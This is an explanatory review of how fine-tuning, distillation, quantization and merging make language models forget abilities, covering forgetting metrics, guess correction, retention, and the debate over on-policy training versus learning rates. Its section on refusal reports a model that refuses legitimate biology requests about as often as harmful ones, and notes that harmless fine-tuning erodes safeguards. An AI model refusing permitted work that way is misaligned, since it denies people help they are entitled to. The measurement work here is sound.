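# Capability loss and forgetting in fine-tuned, distilled and compressed language models

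## What does a derivative model inherit, and how is a loss measured?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most models are later modified. People train them further on legal documents or code, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, use their answers to teach smaller models, and average them with other models. The model that supplies the weights or answers is the parent, and the resulting model is a derivative. Saying that a derivative inherits a behaviour means only that the behaviour still shows up on a test after the modification.

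Derivative models often lose abilities that nobody meant to remove. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on legal data. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, rose by only 0.4%, but its score for stability across languages dropped by 16.4%. Anyone who checked only the exam would have missed this loss. Researchers call such losses forgetting and have studied them in much smaller neural networks since the late 1980s.

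### How people make derivative models

Training begins with pretraining, which starts from random weights and adjusts them over an enormous body of text to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The model acquires most of its factual knowledge at this stage. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good replies, and developers usually add training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. This later training also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. An instruction-tuned model is therefore already a derivative of its base model.

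The basic method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each training example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, and training changes the weights to reduce the average loss −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, so a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

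SFT trains a model on answers from another source, while on-policy training uses answers the model generates itself. A reward function or a stronger model scores these answers, and the update makes the better ones more likely. Because the model generates the answers, the training text stays close to what it would have written anyway.

Derivative models differ widely in how far their weights have moved from the parent's, so the label "fine-tuned" gives a user very little information about how much of the parent is left. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the task vector, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the parent's weights, relative to the size of the parent's weights. The ratio was 0.6% for s1.1, a model trained on a small set of reasoning examples. Among two other reasoning models, it was 1.8%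 for OpenThinker and just above 20% for OpenThinker3. It was 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder, which went through a further round of pretraining on code.

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's output probabilities or to reproduce the answers the teacher generates. The student receives none of the teacher's weights. For example, DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from the much larger R1, so each model got its starting weights from Qwen or Llama and its training answers from R1.

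Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, usually without any further training. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16, so the procedure rounds each weight to one of those 16. This shrinks the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. Some schemes also round the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while it runs. Pruning sets some weights to zero, or removes entire rows or layers.

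Merging combines the weights of several models into a single model, usually without further training. The simplest method is to average the weights. The models generally need to have the same shape and, in practice, a common ancestor. Interpolation toward the parent is a special case that mixes a derivative with its own parent. The new weights are α times the parent's plus (1 − α) times the derivative's, with α between 0 and 1.

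### The claim that capability survives and safety does not

A common view is that a derivative model keeps the original's capabilities but loses its safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, call this "asymmetric fragility". They found that after fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples, models that had refused almost all harmful requests answered many of them, while their general usefulness declined only mildly. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) starts from a similar observation, that fine-tuning on mathematics problems can break a model's safeguards. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 models, raises the same concern about distillation.

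The claim that capability survives modification while safety does not is false if fine-tuning, quantization and merging also remove skills, even where they reduce safety more. The remaining question is whether the same modification removes a larger share of safety than of capability. Answering it requires a common scale, which is difficult because capability is usually scored as the percentage of right answers on a fixed set of questions, and safety as the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

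### Counting what a model forgets

Many studies measure forgetting as a drop in average score. *InstructReplay* (2026), for example, runs five benchmarks before and after fine-tuning and takes the mean decline. It counts any improvement as zero, so a gain in coding does not offset a loss in mathematics. Within each benchmark, though, gains on some questions still offset losses on others.

Suppose a parent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and its derivative answers 58.

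| | Derivative right | Derivative wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parent right | 48 | 12 |
| Parent wrong | 10 | 30 |

The score fell by 2 points because the derivative fails 12 questions that the parent answered correctly, a fifth of the parent's correct answers, and correctly answers 10 that the parent missed. Harmon and colleagues call the 12 forgetting and the 10 backward transfer. They count the two separately because facts are not interchangeable. Knowing one US president, for example, does not make up for forgetting another. Item-level counting needs this newer sense of backward transfer. In the older sense from continual learning research, which *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) still uses, backward transfer is the average net change on earlier tasks, and a negative value signals forgetting.

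This definition counts any failure on an item the parent got right as forgetting, even if the model still has the knowledge, so the cause has to be investigated separately. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that assigned the correct answer to a variable and printed it, which the automatic marking could not read. They also found that testing base models with a chat-style prompt produced a lot of apparent forgetting, most of which disappeared when the prompt gave a few worked examples instead.

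Real models behave like the invented hundred-question example above. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared quantized models with their 16-bit originals on seven tasks. The quantized models' accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the originals', yet up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

Changes from wrong to right nearly balance changes from right to wrong, even though a wrong answer has only one correct option to move to and a right answer has several wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options. Rounding noise is more likely to change an answer when the gap is small, and the gap tends to be smaller for wrong answers. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a four-option exam across many subjects, the gap averaged 0.758 when the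 model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of that model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones.

Dutta and colleagues concede that flips may not matter if accuracy holds and the job closely resembles the benchmark. Most jobs do not resemble it closely, and on MT-Bench, a test of free-form conversation, the compressed models with many flips did markedly worse than their parents. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models and counted how often the top-ranked token changed, whether or not the change made an answer wrong. This flip rate closely followed the total variation between copy and original, which is half the summed absolute difference between their next-token probabilities (the median ratio was 1.05). When two compressors had clearly different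 flip rates, the one with more flips had the better score on KL divergence, the more usual measure, in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

### Lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test some flips are pure luck. A model that guessed correctly before fine-tuning and guesses wrongly afterwards appears to have forgotten something it never knew. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens with a simple model of answering: on each question the model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess. Random guessing produces k − 1 failures for each success, so if a is the accuracy, the share of questions that the model got right by luck is

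x = (1 − a)/(k − 1).

A flip due to chance needs a lucky hit before and an error after. If the two events are independent, the expected share of such flips is

chance forgetting = x_pre × (1 − a_post),

where "pre" refers to the parent and "post" to the derivative. Subtracting this from the raw forgetting, and treating any negative result as zero, gives the corrected figure.

Harmon and colleagues give the example of a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, with raw forgetting of 10 points. The share of questions the parent answered correctly by luck is 0.20/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the derivative's error rate of 30% gives 2 points of chance forgetting, so by their formula the corrected figure is 8 points. However, the first version of their paper, from October 2025, puts it at "about 6%", and the 2026 conference version repeats this.

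The correction can be much larger than that. In the table of 100 four-option questions, chance accounts for 5.6 of the 12 forgotten items. The expected number of lucky gains is also 5.6, so backward transfer falls from 10 to 4.4 and the net change stays at −2.

Both assumptions behind the formula are rough. Models do not guess evenly. Dutta and colleagues noticed that when a wrong answer changed, it changed to the correct option more often than chance would predict. The independence assumption is weaker still. If the derivative is still guessing at the questions that the parent guessed at, and guesses afresh, a correct guess by the parent has a three-in-four chance of becoming an error rather than a 30% chance, and the correction in the 80-to-70 example grows from 2 points to 5. If the derivative repeats the parent's guesses exactly, there are no chance flips to remove. Harmon and colleagues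 checked their figures against a stricter count, which kept only questions where two runs with different random seeds agreed both before and after training, and the two measures correlated closely. The correction is probably good enough for comparing models, but less trustworthy as an exact count of lost facts.

### Retention

Comparing losses across tests takes a ratio. Retention is the share of the parent's score, above the floor of the test, that the derivative keeps:

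retention = (derivative score − floor)/(parent score − floor).

The floor is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on a four-option test and about zero on a generative test, where the model writes its answer freely. If a model's score on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, retention is 45/55, or 82%, whereas dividing 70 by 80 gives 87.5%. The difference is much larger for weak models. If the score falls from 40% to 30%, the parent was 15 points above the floor and the derivative is 5 points above it, so retention is 33%, whereas dividing the raw scores gives 75%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small quantized models, estimates the share of answers lost as one minus retention.

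Retention is a net measure, so gains on some questions can hide losses on others. The derivative in the table retains 94% of its parent's score above chance (33/35) but fails a fifth of the questions its parent answered correctly. A study that reports only one of these numbers omits information a user would want.

### Attack success and refusal

The standard safety score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives an answer judged unsafe, so a lower score is safer. The judge is usually another language model.

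Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rate (ASR) do not support the conclusions people draw from them. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities (similar requests, similar criteria for success, the same rule for combining attempts) and the judge measures those quantities accurately. Changing only the rule for combining attempts can change the rate substantially. If a model answers unsafely one time in ten, its ASR is 10% on single attempts and 27% if one success in three independent attempts is enough.

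The software around the model can also change the attack success rate (ASR). In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to GPT-5.2 directly and then through Biomni, a system that gives a model scientific tools and instructions. ASR rose from 2% to 24% with the weights unchanged. A higher ASR in a derivative is evidence about the modification only if the prompts, tools and judge stayed fixed.

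The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model explicitly declines. It and the ASR do not add up to 100%, because some replies neither refuse nor give usable harmful help. Lee and colleagues recorded a mean ASR of 2.7% and a refusal rate of 46.0% for GPT-6-Luna, so about half of its replies did neither. Some replies of this kind are harmless because the model got the chemistry wrong, and Lee and colleagues doubt that such errors will prevent harm for long as models improve. A high refusal rate also doesn't show that a model refuses the right requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biological research prompts, Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model tested but scored close to zero on Youden's J, meaning that it refused requests it should have answered about as often as those it should have refused.

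OpenAI has moved its training away from refusal as the goal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. For GPT-5, they rewarded the answer itself, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a general but harmless reply can score higher than a bare refusal. A model trained this way may refuse less often than its predecessor and still be safer. Refusal is only one part of safety, since models can also reproduce private text from their training data or state falsehoods with confidence, and a refusal rate is a poor measure of either. Tests of harmful requests also have no obvious chance level to use as the floor in a retention ratio.

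## How much general ability does fine-tuning remove?

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic interference, in which a neural network that learns one body of material and then another can lose the first because both rounds of training adjust the same weights. Later work reviewed by Harmon and colleagues suggested that broad pretraining makes a network less prone to this loss. But in a 2023 study of language models with one to seven billion parameters, Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning cut MMLU scores by about 10% and that the larger models forgot more.

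Much of this research trains a model on a series of separate tasks, which is not how companies usually make the models they release. Harmon and colleagues tested released models and mostly found milder losses. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which included some of the same models, later reported that general scores fell by 33.2 points on average. Both results can be right, because the two groups used very different tests.

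### Losses on multiple-choice exams

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 derivatives with their parents on 12 benchmarks covering close to 100 subjects. Each model usually reasoned in writing before giving the letter of its answer. The figures below, from the October 2025 version of the study, are percentages of all questions after correcting for lucky guesses. "Gained" means the parent was wrong and the derivative was right.

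| Training stage | Models | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ and R1-Distill, 7B to 32B | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
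| Reasoning training from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training on little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training on much data | Seven models, 7B to 32B | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting moderate when it lies between 10% and 20%, so most of these losses are low by their standard. But these are percentages of all the questions, including those the parent model couldn't answer before tuning. The researchers estimate that the 7B Qwen2.5 base model could really answer 58.6% of the questions, so the 8.2% it forgot in instruction tuning is about 14% of what it could have lost.

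By this measure, larger models forget less. Instruction tuning removed 17% of the 3B Qwen2.5 model's knowledge, 14% at 7B, 11% at 14B and 9% at 32B. The trend is weaker in the raw figures because a larger model starts with more right answers to lose.

The gains are concentrated in mathematics and logic. The 8B Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers gained 35.0% of the mathematics questions and forgot 3.3%. Some of that gain probably comes from the prompt. MMLU subjects make up most of the mathematics group, and the derivatives reasoned in writing before answering MMLU questions, while the base models did not. The prompt can't explain all of the gains, because the s1.1 models gained 9 to 12% of the mathematics questions and forgot 3 to 7%, even though their instruction-tuned parents got the same kind of prompt.

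Losses tend to be largest in two groups of tasks that Harmon and colleagues label culture and knowledge. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B forgot 25.3% of the culture questions and 20.6% of the knowledge questions, compared with 7.3% in mathematics. These labels are broader than the tests they cover. The culture group contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. The knowledge group includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories, as well as two general-knowledge parts of MMLU. Questions on history, law and politics are in a separate liberal arts group, where the same model forgot only 7.6%. The result is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning is especially likely to remove knowledge of facts about the world.

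OpenMath2, an 8B model for mathematics, lost the most, at more than half of its parent's knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost about 43%. Harmon and colleagues read its answers and found that it often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Two Nemotron models for code lost 17.7% and 14.9%. Part of their measured loss came from answers placed inside code, which the automatic marking could not read. Models of this kind also often wrote a number instead of a letter when the options were numbers. For the conference version, Harmon and colleagues added a language model as a judge to catch such answers.

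### Where the 33-point loss comes from

Tang and colleagues compared 19 derivative models with their parents. Sixteen of the derivatives were popular public models, eight for mathematics and eight for coding, all made from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal. The table lists every test of general ability, with the average score in percent.

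| Derivatives | Test | What counts as success | Parent | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | IFEval | Obeying explicit instructions on format, length and wording | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics | MathIF | Obeying format rules attached to a mathematics problem | 50.1 | 21.3 |
| Mathematics | MGSM | Using the word for "answer" in the right language | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Coding | IFEval | As above | 75.0 | 45.1 |
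| Coding | LiveCodeBenchIF | Writing exactly three comment lines | 31.5 | 19.1 |
| Coding | SQuAD2.0 | Answering from an English passage | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Coding | FQuAD2.0 | Answering from a French passage | 81.0 | 66.2 |
| Coding | CoQA | Answering the last question in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Coding | ACPBench | Answering yes-or-no questions about planning | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | NutriBench, non-English | Replying in the language of the meal description | 77.3 | 1.9 |
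| Nutrition | NutriBench, non-food | Noticing that the input is not food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

The 33.2-point figure is the plain average of these 11 drops. Two of them, 75.4 and 76.2 points, come from three small nutrition models. Without those two, the average is 23.7 points.

The nutrition models are an extreme case. Tang and colleagues trained them for ten passes over 40,000 English meal descriptions, with every answer in the same layout. Afterwards, one model responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. The models did not follow the prompt, which told them to reply in the user's language and to flag anything that was not food. The scoring was crude, since it searched replies for phrases such as "contributes about", but a drop from 98.8% to 22.6% is too large for that to explain.

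None of the 11 rows is a general exam like MMLU. Even MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in ten languages, is scored here only on whether the model introduced its answer with the right word. Most of the 33.2-point loss therefore reflects failures to follow instructions about form, language or scope. The exceptions are the three reading tests and the planning test, where the coding models lost 20.8 points on average. Odd formatting is less likely to explain the losses on the reading tests, because a language model judged the answers. The drop on ACPBench, the planning test, is the smallest in the table, but it understates the loss because guessing scores about 50% on yes-or-no questions. Measured above that baseline, retention was (65.9 − 50)/(77.0 − 50), or 59%.

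For models that appear in both studies, the measured loss depends heavily on the test. The 32B version of s1.1 forgot only 3.9% of the questions in the exams that Harmon and colleagues used. On MathIF, Tang and colleagues also counted how often a model solved the problem and obeyed the format rules in the same reply. The parent model did both 31.9% of the time, but s1.1 did so only 17.6% of the time, despite its extra training in mathematics. A user who needs answers in a particular format would be better off with the parent.

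### Letting the parent write the final answer

Harmon and colleagues found that mixing some of the parent's weights back into a derivative did not reliably reduce forgetting. Tang and colleagues leave both models' weights unchanged and run the two in sequence, a method they call SFT-as-context. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The parent then receives the question and that answer, with an instruction to keep the answer unless it contains a definite error or breaks an explicit requirement.

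Combining a fine-tuned model with its parent, the model before fine-tuning, worked well in the reported tests. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the parents averaged 11.3%, the fine-tuned models 56.0% and the combination 53.8%. On the general tests, the combination scored within 2.2 points of the parents on average. In one example, the fine-tuned model solved a polynomial problem but used capital letters, which the prompt prohibited, and the parent copied the solution in lowercase.

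The parent supplies the general ability here, so the method does not show that the fine-tuned model still has it. In a control experiment, Tang and colleagues had the fine-tuned nutrition models revise their own answers under the same instructions. The share of replies in the right language went from 1.9% to 1.3%, compared with 73.7% when the parent did the revising. Self-revision did not restore the ability, but that doesn't prove the ability is gone. Anyone who uses the method has to keep the parent and pay to run both models.

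SFT-as-context did much worse at restoring safety. Tang and colleagues took seven models with weights edited to stop them refusing, and passed their answers to the original parent models. The average attack success rate was 17.4% for the parents alone, 71.1% for the edited models, and 62.3% for the parents when given the edited models' answers. The parents, whose weights were unchanged, mostly kept a harmful draft because the prompt told them to keep it unless it was wrong. The result therefore reflects a weakness of the prompt and is not evidence that safety is harder to inherit.

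### Losses in everyday behaviour

CapTrack, the test suite that Thede and colleagues built from 28 existing benchmarks, covers conversation habits as well as knowledge. They fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. Each supervised training set had 60,000 examples, half of them general. They report relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10%. These are their averages for supervised fine-tuning on the legal data:

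| Change from the parent | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | little change |
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of replies | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

The Llama models also lost 16.6% on conversations that require a model to remember earlier commitments, and up to 29.4% on tests in other languages. Gemma models barely changed on the language tests, but they became less likely to attempt requests with missing information, with a drop of 54.9%. Losses varied by model family, and no family had the smallest losses on every test.

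Thede and colleagues accept that some of these changes are trade-offs. A lawyer, for example, may well prefer a shorter reply without bullet points. The paper's overall average for supervised fine-tuning, −12.7%, combines these trade-offs with clear failures, so it is a poor estimate of how much capability the models lost. The drops in instruction following and multi-turn conversation are harder to justify as trade-offs.

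The same study also compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and uses a frozen copy of the parent to discourage large departures from it. With the amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size matched to supervised fine-tuning, DPO produced an average change of −2.7%. Scores in other languages still fell by around 9% in some models, more than refusal of unsafe requests, which fell by 1.1% in Qwen models and 7.1% in Llama models.

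### What separates mild losses from severe ones

The most consistent feature of the severe cases is training answers that all look alike. The nutrition models learned a single layout and used it for everything. The Nemotron models learned to write code and put exam answers inside it. In the CapTrack experiments, supervised fine-tuning made replies shorter and more uniform in length. None of these studies varied the output format while holding everything else fixed, so they don't show that uniform answers cause the loss, though that explanation fits both the kind of failure and its size.

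Narrow subject matter explains less of the forgetting than one might expect. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the OpenThinker models forgot less than the coding models because their training data covered more subjects. Thede and colleagues tested this idea more directly by replacing their legal training set with an equal amount of Tülu 3, a large general-purpose collection. Models trained on Tülu 3 did better on rephrased questions but lost slightly more in mathematics and reasoning, so there was no consistent benefit. The test is weakened by the fact that half of the legal set was already general, but removing that half also had mixed effects. Covering more subjects probably helps mainly when it also makes the form of the answers more varied.

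The training stage matters because it determines which abilities the parent already has and could lose. A base model hardly follows instructions, so instruction tuning can only improve that skill. It also makes the model's existing knowledge easier to retrieve with an ordinary question. Further training can overwrite the habits of an instruction-tuned parent, the kind used in both the CapTrack experiments and the tests by Tang and colleagues. The training method also matters. Eleven models that developers trained further with reinforcement learning averaged 42.6% on IFEval, against 42.8% for their parents. Those parents were already reasoning models with weak scores, 36.8% at 1.5B and 58.8% at 7B, so they had less instruction-following ability to lose than an ordinary chat model.

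Studies disagree on how model size affects forgetting. Luo and colleagues found more forgetting in larger models, Harmon and colleagues found less, and Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship. The cleanest comparison comes from s1.1, which applies one small dataset to Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. This fine-tuning removed 12% of the parent model's knowledge at 7B, 7% at 14B and 5% at 32B. Larger models seem to forget less when the training is the same, but differences in training can easily outweigh the effect of size. The 14B Nemotron coding model lost about 21% of its parent's knowledge, compared with 12% for the 7B s1.1 model.

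## What decides how much a model forgets during fine-tuning?

Two copies of the same model can reach about the same accuracy on a new task but lose very different amounts of general ability. Since 2025 researchers have disagreed about why. Some argue that a model forgets less when it learns from answers it wrote itself (on-policy training) than when it learns from answers from another source. Others point to the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights. They argue that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did badly in the best-known comparisons because the researchers ran it at too high a rate.

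### The case for on-policy training

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use (choosing the right software call for a request). They trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. As accuracy on the new task rose, the reinforcement learning models kept nearly all of their scores on six general benchmarks, while the SFT models' scores fell, most steeply in mathematics.

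The proposed mechanism starts from the fact that a task usually has many correct ways to answer. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces, so it shifts probability among them and tends to settle on correct behaviour close to the parent's. SFT pulls the model toward whatever answers the dataset contains, however unlikely the parent was to write them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal measure the distance by the KL divergence between the parent π₀ and the derivative π,

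KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)],

summed over possible answers y and averaged over prompts x from the new task. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy nearest the parent. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), and a condition that neural networks do not generally meet.

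In one experiment, researchers trained a small image classifier to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so any even digit was a correct label for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothes. For both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, forgetting followed the same curve as a function of KL divergence from the parent model (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting less well, with an R² of at most 0.58. The researchers then worked out which correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its parent and ran SFT on those, which caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that a model doesn't have to write its own training answers to limit forgetting, as long as the answers stay close to what the parent would have produced.

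*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger gap. SFT on MMLU questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tests by 38.5 points. GRPO on the same questions raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tests.

Apart from the source of its answers, GRPO differs from SFT in that it usually penalizes drift from the parent model and weights each answer by how it compares with the rest of its group. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, forgetting stayed low except in Llama models trained on IFEval, the instruction-following test. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without the group comparison, reduced learning but caused little extra forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal ruled out another possible explanation, the use of wrong answers as negative examples. An on-policy method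 without negative examples behaved like GRPO, and an offline method with them behaved like SFT.

The answers also need to come from a fairly recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues had the parent write all the training answers in advance and kept only the correct ones, the 1B Llama model trained on MMLU lost 34.6 points, more than the 28.9 it lost on answers from a 70B model. Qwen models that wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data forgot little or nothing. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* both report that SFT on answers from reinforcement learning keeps most of the benefit. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* describes the same effect in models that handle both images and text.

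### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many datasets contain only demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, designed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this case. For a prompt x and a demonstration d, ordinary SFT minimises

L_SFT = −Σₜ log π(dₜ | x, d₁…dₜ₋₁),

so the model practises predicting each token of the demonstration from the tokens before it. In SDFT the model first writes its own answer y without seeing the demonstration. A second copy, the teacher, has the demonstration in its prompt and gives probabilities for the next token at every point in y. Training moves the student toward those probabilities:

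L_SDFT = E_{y∼π(·|x)} Σₜ KL(π_T(· | x, d, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)).

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The paper's main equation has the divergence the other way round, but Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that the version above worked best and used it in their experiments.

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) needs a teacher that is good at the task and close to the parent model. The teacher is the parent itself, shown a demonstration. On tool use, the 7B Qwen2.5 model solved 42% of examples alone and all of them when it saw the demonstration. The teacher's divergence from the parent was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After training, SDFT scored 70.6% on tool use and SFT scored 63.2%. On six general tests, the parent averaged 65.5%, SDFT 65.4% and SFT 56.0%.

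The form of the training answers can also damage a model. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, was trained on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT shortened its average reply from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy on the medical task it was trained for from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the reply length. The drop under SFT fits the losses that uniform training answers caused in the nutrition and coding models.

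SDFT took about four times as long to train as SFT. With a 3B model, it also learned less than SFT, because a small model makes poor use of the demonstration. *Denser ≠ Better* tested a related on-policy self-distillation method that sped up learning within the training domain but did not prevent forgetting, and sometimes collapsed outside that domain.

### The reply from learning rates

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tried several learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples behind each update) and kept the settings with the best validation score on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that choosing settings this way can make SFT seem to cause much more forgetting than it has to. On the same tool-use data, SFT with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64 reached 67.4% on the new task and 54.3% on the general tests.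 At 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, it reached 66.3% and 63.5%, close to the parent's general score of 65.0%. The first setting therefore scored about one point higher on the new task but about nine points lower on the general tests.

They then reran four of the comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell below gives the change on the new task, followed by the average change on five other tests, both in points.

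| Model and new task | SFT, higher rate | SFT, lower rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In the first row, the higher-rate run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128, and the lower-rate run used 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16. Both runs trained on the same answers, so the source of those answers cannot explain a 33-point loss that disappears at the lower learning rate and batch size. It is not certain which rate Chen and colleagues originally used. Their appendix gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8B models, while Joshi and colleagues took 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the released training script. The rerun reproduced losses of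 roughly the published size.

Chen and colleagues had already tried a lower learning rate. It reduced forgetting, but the model learned too little, even after ten passes through the data. Batch size may explain the different outcome. With 12,000 training examples, a batch size of 128 gives about 94 updates per pass, while a batch size of 16 gives 750, enough that small steps can add up to sufficient learning. Their simulation with bell curves, meant to show why SFT forgets more, has a similar weakness. The run representing SFT forgot a lot, but its learning rate was 15 times that of the run representing reinforcement learning. At the lower rate, it failed to learn the new task.

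On-policy training can still limit forgetting better than lower-rate SFT. In both 1B rows of the table, GRPO lost almost nothing, while lower-rate SFT lost 3 to 4 points. SDFT also has an advantage on some tasks, most clearly the US bar exam. Joshi and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen2.5 model on 1,501 worked bar-exam questions, swept the settings for both methods, and picked the run of each with the best sum of new-task gain and change in prior ability. SFT gained 23.3 points on the new task and lost 9.9 points of prior ability, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Among runs that lost at most 3 points, the best SFT run gained 7.3 points, compared with 18.5 for SDFT. SDFT also learned more and forgot less than SFT at 14B.

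Joshi and colleagues do not explain why the bar exam is harder for SFT. The small dataset may be the reason. Two passes at a batch size of 16 give fewer than 200 updates, compared with about 500 for tool use, so SFT may need large steps to learn the material at all. On chemistry and tool use, where there was more data, well-tuned SFT and SDFT performed about equally. SFT could also learn chemistry and then tool use without losing the chemistry when the second stage used a lower learning rate and a smaller batch.

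SDFT also needed careful settings. On chemistry, choosing the run with the best new-task score doubled its loss of general capability, from 3.2 to 6.4 points. Its advantage was that a wider range of learning rates gave good learning with tolerable forgetting. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* similarly reports that GRPO caused little forgetting throughout, while forgetting under SFT depended heavily on the learning rate. On-policy training may therefore be most useful to people who cannot test many settings or measure every capability they want to keep.

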